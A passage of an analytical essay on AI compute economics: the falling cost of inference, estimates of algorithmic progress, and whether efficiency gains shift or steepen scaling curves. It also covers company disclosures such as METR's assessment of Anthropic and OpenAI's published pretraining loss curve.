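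RL also improves some skills much more than others. Tan and colleagues found steady gains on mathematics problems outside the training set but only marginal ones in programming and science, while larger models got worse at a logic puzzle. Forethought argues that RL's main value is probably in how well it carries over to unfamiliar tasks, but there is no agreed way to measure that. Since RL comes after pretraining and fine-tuning, a clean experiment would also have to control for choices made in those stages.

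Companies disclose too little about their post-training compute for Epoch AI to estimate a reliable trend from published models. When a reasoning model scores higher, an outside analyst often can't tell how much of the improvement came from RL and how much from a better pretrained model.

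## Does cheaper inference bend the cost curve?

The price of a given level of AI performance falls severalfold each year, and it falls fastest for levels that models have only recently reached. Hard questions get cheaper faster than easy ones, probably mostly because models reached the harder levels more recently. If so, the cost curve can shift without changing shape, even though the difference looks like a change of slope. Meanwhile, the best available model has become more expensive to run.

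### Where the savings come from

A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes, so the cost of an answer is roughly

cost = 2 × active parameters × tokens × price per operation

A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes 1,000 tokens performs 2 × 10^14 operations. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and achieves 3 × 10^14 operations a second, the answer takes two-thirds of a second and costs about 0.04 cents. Real costs are often higher because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

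The largest saving probably comes from using smaller models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay whose author claims no expertise in training language models, argues that distillation explains most of the fall in inference costs. As the biggest models improve, so do the small models that learn from their outputs, which then reach thresholds that used to require a big model. Developers can also train a small model for longer. Part of the saving moves compute from inference to training, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

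Small models can recall only a limited number of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. At a fixed size, newer models gained only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the parameters needed for a given score had halved every 3.5 months, as they have on reasoning tests, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. A search tool can supply the missing facts, but the model then has to read the results.

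Sparse (mixture-of-experts) models use only some of their parameters for each token. The February essay estimates the gain at two to three times. In the data behind *The Price of Progress*, sparse models are the cheapest open models at moderate and high scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, but dense models are the cheapest at low scores. The paper suggests that each expert may need a minimum size, and routing tokens between experts adds overhead.

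Low-precision arithmetic stores each parameter in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for parameters to a quarter, and many chips also calculate faster with shorter numbers. Each parameter needs at least one bit, so the reduction from 16 bits can't exceed a factor of 16, and rounding errors usually make the model worse well before that.

Attention also needs memory, because the model keeps a set of numbers for every earlier token. A model with 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer, where each head stores 256 two-byte numbers, needs 2.6 megabytes per token, or 262 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. With multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share the same 256 numbers for each token, which cuts the total to about 4 gigabytes. The first version lowered quality, but later designs recovered most of the loss. Once this memory is small compared with the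 memory the parameters take up, shrinking it further saves little.

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Checking a few tokens takes little longer than writing one, since the chip has to read the large model's parameters from memory either way. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability p, a draft of k tokens yields on average

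(1 − p^(k+1)) / (1 − p)

tokens per check. With p = 0.8 and k = 4, that is about 3.4. However long the draft, the average stays below 1/(1 − p), or 5, and the drafting itself takes time.

Better software can also keep chips busier. The February essay's guess is that a crude first implementation might leave room for a 20-fold improvement, and a mature one perhaps threefold. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so an operator whose chips are busy 40% of the time can gain at most a factor of 2.5 this way.

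Hardware is getting cheaper with no comparable limit in sight, but progress is slower. *The Price of Progress* assumes that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, so the same money buys 1.43 times as much each year. New chips may improve inference by more than their gain in arithmetic speed, because inference also depends on memory and on communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. But memory is expensive, making up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

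Most of these methods can therefore deliver a large saving only once. The price can keep falling by the same factor every year only if hardware improves, the large models used for distillation improve, or researchers keep finding new methods.

### Why the estimates differ

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell on average by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In their most striking example, a model from OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna, released just under 18 months later, both score 75% on GPQA Diamond. The cost per question fell 725-fold between them, from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, or about 80-fold a year. This decline is much faster than the average partly because it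 is measured from the launch price of a newly reached level.

*The Price of Progress* asked how much of the decline comes from better methods. The researchers multiplied historical token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so a model that reasons at length counts as expensive even if its tokens are cheap. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and fitted

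log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · (score) + β₂ · (time)

with the score on a logit scale, log(score/(1 − score)). To separate the causes, they compared all models with open-weight ones, which anybody can host and which therefore leave little room for a profit margin. They then divided out the fall in hardware costs:

| Cause of the yearly price fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME (competition mathematics) |
| --- | --- | --- |
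| Shrinking margins | 1.15 times | 2.5 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43 times | 1.43 times |
| Better algorithms and data, including distillation | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| All causes multiplied | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

The first row matters for forecasting because, as *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* points out, competition stops lowering prices once they reach the competitive level, while technical progress can continue.

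The third row is less certain than the agreement between 3.2 and 3.3 makes it look. The 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8. When the researchers included every open model instead of only the best value ones, the price fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. They think many developers were optimising for things other than cost on this benchmark.

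The "densing law" measures efficiency in parameters, not prices. In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University defined a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number the model has. A model with a density of 2 performs like a reference model twice its size. According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), Xiao's team fitted the trend to 29 open base models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is about a 12-fold increase a year.

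That is close to Roodman and Bye's 13-fold, but mostly by coincidence. Density doesn't account for hardware, profit margins or the number of tokens in an answer. It also counts the full gain from training a small model on far more text, although this moves cost from inference to training. The trend follows the densest models, so any that developers had trained for the benchmarks would raise it.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives an estimate at the low end, based on 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model, so same-model prices fell by only about 10% a year. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, a factor of e^0.73, or 2.1. This index covers the whole market and measures the price per token, whereas Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach each score. The index is also sensitive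 to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the decline.

Two other estimates are higher than Roodman and Bye's. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026) calculates that the cost of a given level of performance falls about 30-fold a year. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* implies a 64-fold yearly fall on two coding benchmarks.

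| Estimate | What stays fixed | Yearly fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu, same model | The model | 1.1 times |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Estimated capability, per token | 2.1 times |
| *The Price of Progress*, algorithms only | Benchmark score, hardware and margins removed | about 3 times |
| *The Price of Progress*, all causes | Benchmark score | 5–10 times |
| *Densing Law of LLMs* | Benchmark performance, in parameters | 12 times |
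| Roodman and Bye | Score on five benchmarks | 13 times |
| CatalystNeuro | Score on a combined index, per task | about 30 times |
| Coding tasks | Score on two coding benchmarks | 64 times |

The threefold figure is the most relevant to how much less computation an answer needs, while the higher figures are more useful to a customer who wants a known task done as cheaply as possible.

### Does every level get cheaper at the same rate?

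Let c(q, t) be the lowest cost of an answer at capability level q on date t. If every level gets cheaper at the same rate r, then

log c(q, t) = a(q) − r · t

The function a(q) describes how much more a better answer costs. If r is the same at every quality level, time moves the whole curve down without changing its slope. The slope changes when r depends on q. For example, if higher quality levels get cheaper faster, the curve flattens, and a step up in quality costs relatively less than it used to.

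None of the single yearly rates above can test whether the slope changes. The formula in *The Price of Progress* has one coefficient for score and one for time, so it assumes parallel curves. The densing law has the same problem. If density doubles equally at all sizes, every model behaves as if it had twice the parameters, which shifts the curve without changing α, the exponent in the scaling law for model size. *Densing Law of LLMs* suggests that developers can raise α through better data and methods, but a larger α would make density grow with model size.

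*The Price of Progress* relaxed the assumption in a second analysis, which grouped models by GPQA Diamond score. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. This seems to be strong evidence that the curve is flattening.

But the prices of two fixed levels can't fall at such different rates for long. Suppose the higher level costs 100 times as much as the lower one. At those rates, it would cost 5.5 times as much after one year and only 0.3 times as much after two. That is impossible, because a model that can reach the higher level can also reach the lower one, so the lower level can never cost more.

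Price data that Epoch AI published in 2025 show what happens instead. The table gives the cheapest price per million tokens among models that reached each GPQA Diamond score:

| Date | 33% (GPT-4's score) | 50% (GPT-4 Turbo's) | 56% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet's) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | $15.00 | $15.00 | no model |
| Mid-May 2024 | $0.13 | $7.50 | no model |
| End of September 2024 | $0.13 | $2.19 | $2.19 |
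| End of December 2024 | $0.12 | $0.12 | $0.48 |
| February 2025 | $0.12 | $0.12 | $0.18 |

From November 2023 to December 2024, the price of a 33% score and the price of a 50% score fell by the same factor, 125. The price of the lower score fell earlier. It hardly moved from May to December 2024, while the price of the 50% score fell 63-fold, so the curve would seem to have flattened dramatically if you looked only at those months. In December, one small model, Microsoft's Phi 4, was the cheapest option for both scores.

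Epoch AI's 2025 estimates of how fast prices fell ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, partly because some covered performance levels that models had reached only within the previous year. Those levels had the fastest declines, and Epoch AI warned that the rates might not persist. At GPT-4's level on these science questions, the price fell about 40-fold a year over 21 months.

Roodman and Bye found the same dependence on age in their newer data. When a level is new, its price falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

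If the rate at which prices fall depends only on how long ago a capability level was first reached, the cost curve moves without changing shape. Suppose the best capability rises by a steady amount each year, every new level costs the same at launch, and its price then follows the path Roodman and Bye describe. If the rate slows smoothly, the price falls about 38-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. A model one year behind the leader then costs about a 38th as much to run, and one two years behind costs about a 350th. These ratios are the same in 2024 and 2026. The slope at any fixed level flattens as that level ages, but the cost step from last year's best model to this year's stays equally steep.

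If launch prices rise by a constant factor each year, the steps are steeper but still the same from year to year. A change in the path itself would be evidence of a real bend, for example if new levels now got cheaper faster than new levels did in 2023. CatalystNeuro finds that the decline is accelerating, while Roodman and Bye report that coarser data show a similar rate going back to November 2021.

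Differences between subjects are easier to establish. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but 7- to 10-fold in games. The results on factual recall suggest that some abilities get cheaper mainly through hardware and better ways of running large models. So each kind of task may have its own cost curve, falling at its own rate.

### The best model costs more to run

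The price of a given level of performance can fall even as the best model gets more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the record-holding model on its benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The extra cost comes from larger models and, since 2024, from longer reasoning.

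Holding cost constant removes about half of the yearly improvement among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond. The fit implies that paying ten times as much on the same date raises a model's score from 50% to about 79%, while waiting a year and paying the same price raises it to about 66%. In mathematics, by contrast, a model that cost $0.10 to run matched what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier, so waiting helped far more than spending more.

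Users who always move to the newest model may see no savings. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens used faster than the price per token fell. Frontier models can also need far more memory per agent than efficient open models. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

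### Does cheaper AI raise spending on compute?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because they made coal worth using for more things. CatalystNeuro applies this argument, now known as the Jevons paradox, to AI. Lower prices raise total spending only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls, so after a 13-fold price cut, customers would have to buy more than 13 times as much.

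Spending has grown. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Agents add to demand because one request can trigger dozens of model calls. O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI-optimised cloud infrastructure will nearly double in 2026 to more than $42 billion, and that for the first time more of it will go to running models than to training them.

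These totals don't prove that cheaper inference caused the growth. Suppose prices fall 13-fold in a year and a company's spending on inference rises fourfold. If spending would have stayed flat at the old prices, the price cut quadrupled it. But suppose models also improved that year and could do new kinds of work. If that would have raised spending sixfold at the old prices, the price cut reduced it by a third. Nobody has observed what developers would have spent without the efficiency gains. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures also include training, and part of one company's growth may come from customers who left another.

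Some demand could also leave the data centres. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Someone whose task needs only last year's ability can run an open model at home and stop paying for cloud computing. Efficiency probably lowers spending on such fixed tasks, and the rebound in spending comes from new uses and from customers who want the best model.

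Nils Lehr, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss while they build up the technology, so investors are subsidizing part of the fall in prices. He expects the price curve to look much flatter if the companies' operating losses are added to what customers pay.

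## What do AI companies' own figures show?

AI companies know how much compute they used to train their own models, which outside analysts have to guess for most leading models. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have published some of their own figures, which suggest that training has become much more efficient and that progress has sped up since late 2025. But nearly all of these figures measure progress against money or time instead of compute, so they can't show whether the scaling slope has changed.

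### Amodei's compute multipliers

In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described "compute multipliers", which can come from a change to the model's architecture or from a more efficient way of running it on the chips. He wrote that new hardware has the same effect. Companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. He guessed that the scaling curve now shifts by a factor of about 4 per year. He started from the image-recognition study by Hernandez and Brown, which had found a factor of about 1.7 per year. He thought progress had sped up since then, and noted that the older figure left out hardware and running efficiency.

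In Amodei's example of a twofold multiplier, a company could reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. The saving is half at both budgets, so the example assumes that the old and new curves are parallel. It isn't evidence that real multipliers work this way.

Steven Byrnes doubts the fourfold figure. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that Amodei's account implies a gain of at least 3,000 times over seven years, even if progress used to be slower. Byrnes can find less than a tenfold gain from better learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the correction to Kaplan's advice. He credits mixtures of experts with a factor of two or three, several smaller changes with a combined factor of less than 1.5, and tricks that Gundlach and colleagues didn't cover with perhaps another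 factor of two.

He suspects that some of the remaining gain is double counting. Suppose Anthropic's chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. The company doubles the number of chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40%. Its engineers then get the rate back to 60%, which looks like a 1.5-fold gain. The company now performs twice as many operations as before, but multiplying the twofold growth in compute by the engineers' 1.5 gives three. New chips that support less precise arithmetic cause a similar problem, because the engineers who make that arithmetic usable and the hardware analysts may both count the same saving.

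Amodei's wording suggests that his estimate includes some hardware gains. If it includes all of them, we can divide it by 1.49, Epoch AI's estimate of the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar. That leaves about 2.7 times a year, which happens to match the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. But even 2.7 times a year compounds to about 1,000 times over seven years. Better data, which Byrnes counts separately, would have to explain much of the difference between that and his tenfold estimate.

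### How nanochat became 600 times cheaper than GPT-2

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Karpathy put the cost of training it at about $73, for three hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. He estimated that GPT-2 had cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests this split:

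| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Factor per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.26 |
| Code better suited to the chips | 2.5 | 1.14 |
| Better training data | 8 | 1.35 |
| All four multiplied | 600 | 2.49 |

The split is a rough guess that Byrnes says he didn't check in detail, but it shows how much the result depends on whether efficiency is measured in operations or dollars. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations needed, and together they account for a factor of 40, or about 1.7 a year. Comparing the same two models in dollars would give a factor of 2.5 a year. Patel and Han measured a factor of 1.57 a year in FLOP for better recipes and data combined, which is close to the 1.7.

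Whichever unit we use, nanochat shows the saving only at the level of ability GPT-2 reached in 2019. A saving that is 40-fold at that level could be 10-fold or 400-fold for a model as capable as GPT-4.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave outsiders an unusually close look at its data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

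METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

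Unreleased models matter a lot to this result because they don't fit the explanation that Claude Mythos was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could support that explanation.

METR also considered whether the acceleration came from faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, and Anthropic showed it data on the compute used for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident this doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI systems' help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

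Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it published a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

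If training compute didn't cause the speedup, efficiency growth must have sped up by more than the overall rate did. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, treats capability as depending on compute multipliers times training compute in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She estimates that doubling the pace of capabilities through software alone requires multipliers to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

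Three times as fast is a huge change on a logarithmic scale. Suppose multipliers and training compute each used to grow fourfold a year, so effective compute grew 16-fold. If k, the slope of capability against the logarithm of compute, is constant, even doubling the pace requires effective compute to grow 256-fold a year. If training compute still grew fourfold, the multipliers would have to grow 64-fold.

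Doubling k would produce the same trend, as with the break that Ho and colleagues found in April 2024. METR's finding rules out one explanation for the faster pace, but it doesn't show whether the new methods shifted the curve or made it steeper.

### Compute spent on research

Karthik Tadepalli accepts that progress has sped up but thinks METR gives AI too much of the credit. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that researchers need compute to test their ideas. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

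software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. But a company whose researchers have four times as many ideas to test has good reason to give them four times as much compute, and if it does, progress speeds up fourfold.

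On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of that speed-up and the extra compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, and so attributes 44% of the whole acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. His result is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can increase its compute for experiments much faster than its compute for the final training run.

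The weakest assumption is that Anthropic can get more research compute at a constant cost. It may have to pay more for scarce chips or take them from customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli concedes this. By his figures, AI would get 80% of the credit only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. His split also assumes that Anthropic adjusted its compute as the model recommends. Figures on how much Anthropic spent on experiments would be better evidence than either split.

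The scaling curves discussed so far all leave out research compute, as does DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. A company might run thousands of small experiments, find a method that halves the compute for its next model, and report a twofold efficiency gain. The gain is real, and the company can reuse the method in later models. But the gain came partly from the compute used in those experiments, so it doesn't show that ingenuity has replaced compute.

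### What OpenAI's loss curve measures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the chart, which plots each model's loss against its release date. The loss is measured before any post-training, on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase that OpenAI kept out of the training data. The chart covers 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5 in 2022. In the paper's fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

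*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki reports that a later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Between GPT-4 and that model, the loss barely moved for almost three years. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on this measure.

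Training efficiency may have kept improving during that flat stretch. If a new method needs a third of the compute, OpenAI can train a better model with the same compute or an equally good one with a third as much. If it uses less compute, the loss on the chart doesn't change. Only a chart with compute on the horizontal axis would show the gain.

The steep part also has more than one possible explanation. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year and the exponent doesn't change, the loss should fall more and more slowly as it approaches its floor. Unless the measurements are misleading, something must have changed in 2026. OpenAI may have trained much larger models, found better methods, or improved its training data. It may also have found a method with a larger exponent. Since the test text is code, training on more code could lower this loss without helping as much elsewhere.

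Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole text equally well has 11% more loss per token, so a loss of 0.91 becomes 1.01. That increase is larger than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An uncorrected change could hide progress and help explain the flat stretch, though it wouldn't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

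Even perfect measurements wouldn't reveal how much effective compute had grown, because nobody knows the floor for this text. Suppose we try to calculate the growth needed to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76. The table uses the exponents from Gundlach's and Hoffmann's groups, although both come from other kinds of text:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Growth in effective compute if α = 0.093 | Growth if α = 0.154 |
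| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 21 times | 6 times |
| 0.50 | 130 times | 19 times |
| 0.65 | 10,000 times | 270 times |

OpenAI's data are compatible with every entry. To choose one, we would need to know the floor and the exponent, which OpenAI's chart doesn't include. To find the efficiency gain, we would then have to divide by the growth in training compute, which the chart also omits.

### Kaplan's case against relying on loss

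Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own plot of pretraining loss against time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss an excellent research tool for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that loss alone would be a poor basis for limiting AI development, because it misses what reinforcement learning adds.

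Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures behind this argument. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same effect, with scores of 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses.

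Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. The lower bound isn't strict, since a company could deliberately make the loss look bad. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its measured loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable.

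These scores show that the relation between capability and compute can change while α stays the same. They can't show whether RL makes that relation steeper, which it would if GPT-4.5 gained more than 22 points from RL. Testing this would require a version of GPT-4.5 with the same reasoning training as o3, and the comparison doesn't include one.

Combining the two companies' loss curves doesn't help much. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Kaplan warns that readers can compare the curves' shapes but not their heights. But both horizontal axes show time, so even curves of the same shape could come from companies with very different growth in compute.

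### Most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP

On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that some used far less compute. He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute, and that many recent improvements came from better algorithms as well as more compute. McCandlish was also arguing for lower legal compute thresholds.

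McCandlish's limit is surprisingly low. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. If compute had grown fivefold a year since then, a leading model in July 2026 would have used nearly 10^27 FLOP, about ten times the limit. Anthropic may not be typical, however. McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data.

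If analysts have overestimated compute growth, they have probably underestimated efficiency gains. With k at 0.168 and compute growing fivefold a year, Ho and colleagues' trend implied a yearly efficiency gain of 5.3 times. If compute only doubled each year, the same k would imply a gain of about 13 times. But the trend would also fit compute doubling and a gain of 5.3 times if k were steeper, at 0.233.

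We can't tell from McCandlish's limit which of these is right, because it doesn't include the compute used for each point on Anthropic's loss curve. With those figures, an analyst could compare models that used nearly the same compute to calculate how far improved methods had lowered the loss. Detecting a change in slope would require repeating the comparison at a very different amount of compute.

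## What measurement would separate a shift from a change of slope?

Researchers could separate a shift from a change of slope by training methods from several different years at several compute budgets and checking whether the newer methods save a larger factor of compute at larger budgets. The experiments described so far do only part of this. Gundlach's group compared very different methods over a narrow range of compute, while the studies of optimizers and mixtures of experts covered a wider range but only recent methods.

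### Training every method at every budget

Suppose researchers choose an LSTM from 2016, typical Transformers from 2019 and 2023, and a mixture-of-experts model from 2026. They train all four on the same text at five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. At every budget, they try several model sizes and learning rates for each method and keep the lowest loss.

The most direct test compares how much compute an older and a newer method need to reach the same loss, and it doesn't require fitting an exponent. At each loss the older method reached, its compute divided by the newer method's is the compute-equivalent gain. If the gain is the same at every loss, the curve has shifted. If it rises with compute, the newer method's curve is steeper.

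This test doesn't require an estimate of the irreducible loss either. Researchers need that estimate only to convert the result into exponents.

With 20 full-length runs per method at each budget, the whole experiment takes about 9 × 10^23 operations. On chips that rent for $2 an hour and achieve 3 × 10^14 operations a second, that costs about $1.6 million, less than a third of DeepSeek's figure for V3's final training run. The older methods would cost more than this estimate because they use modern chips less efficiently.

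Researchers have to test a gain at many compute budgets because they don't know in advance whether it depends on scale. As Forethought points out, one budget would be enough if they knew it didn't.

The closest template for such an experiment is *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. It compares a standard Transformer with several variants, including one that gets deeper during training. The researchers worked out a separate scaling recipe for each design, and they suspect that earlier studies missed the effect on scaling exponents because those studies didn't do this. At 10^20 FLOP, the standard Transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as the growing one.

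They then trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters on 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the largest budget in their fit, and its loss matched the predicted curve. They estimate a gain of 1.8 times at that budget and project 2.7 times at 10^25 FLOP. Going from 1.55 to 2.7 over five tenfold increases in compute means the gain grows by about 12% each time, which corresponds to an exponent only about 5% larger.

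Check runs like this one matter because a slope measured at small budgets may not hold at larger ones. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* compares optimizers whose exponents differ modestly at small scale but are nearly identical (0.029 to 0.030) at large scale. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends leaving some budgets out of the fit and repeating runs with different random seeds. If the errors at the omitted budgets all have the same sign, the slope or the floor is probably changing.

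### Choices that can spoil the comparison

Poor tuning can look like a change of slope. Suppose an old method's learning rate suits small models, but each tenfold increase in compute leaves its reducible loss a further 1% above what good tuning would give. Its measured exponent will be about 0.004 too low, which is as large as the difference between the exponents of the older-style and modern Transformers (0.089 and 0.093).

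Gundlach and colleagues chose learning rates from short runs that used 5% of the usual amount of text, and the best rate for a short run may not be best for a full one. They also found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128. Researchers may have to work out how to scale an abandoned method before they can measure its slope.

How researchers count FLOP matters most for small models. Gundlach's group measured the operations with software, but many studies estimate them by multiplying parameters by tokens by six, and some leave out the embedding parameters. The group's largest LSTM represents each of 50,257 possible tokens with 384 numbers, so its embeddings take 19.3 million parameters, or 94% of the model. The recurrent layer that processes the text has only about 1.2 million. In the largest Transformer, embeddings make up about 44% of the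 parameters.

Leaving out embeddings would therefore cut the estimated compute of the largest LSTM 17-fold, but that of the largest Transformer only 1.8-fold. Whether embeddings are counted would hardly matter at 10^22 FLOP, where they are a small share of any model. The LSTM's slope was fitted to models that consisted mostly of embeddings, which is another reason to be careful about extending it.

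Counting operations and measuring training time can also lead to different conclusions, as they did for Muon, so researchers should report both. In the model growth experiments, the gain increased with scale by either measure.

Researchers need to use the same training text for every method, and enough of it for the largest models. Otherwise the curves may flatten for reasons unrelated to the method. If they also want to compare old and new training data, they have to use benchmarks instead of loss.

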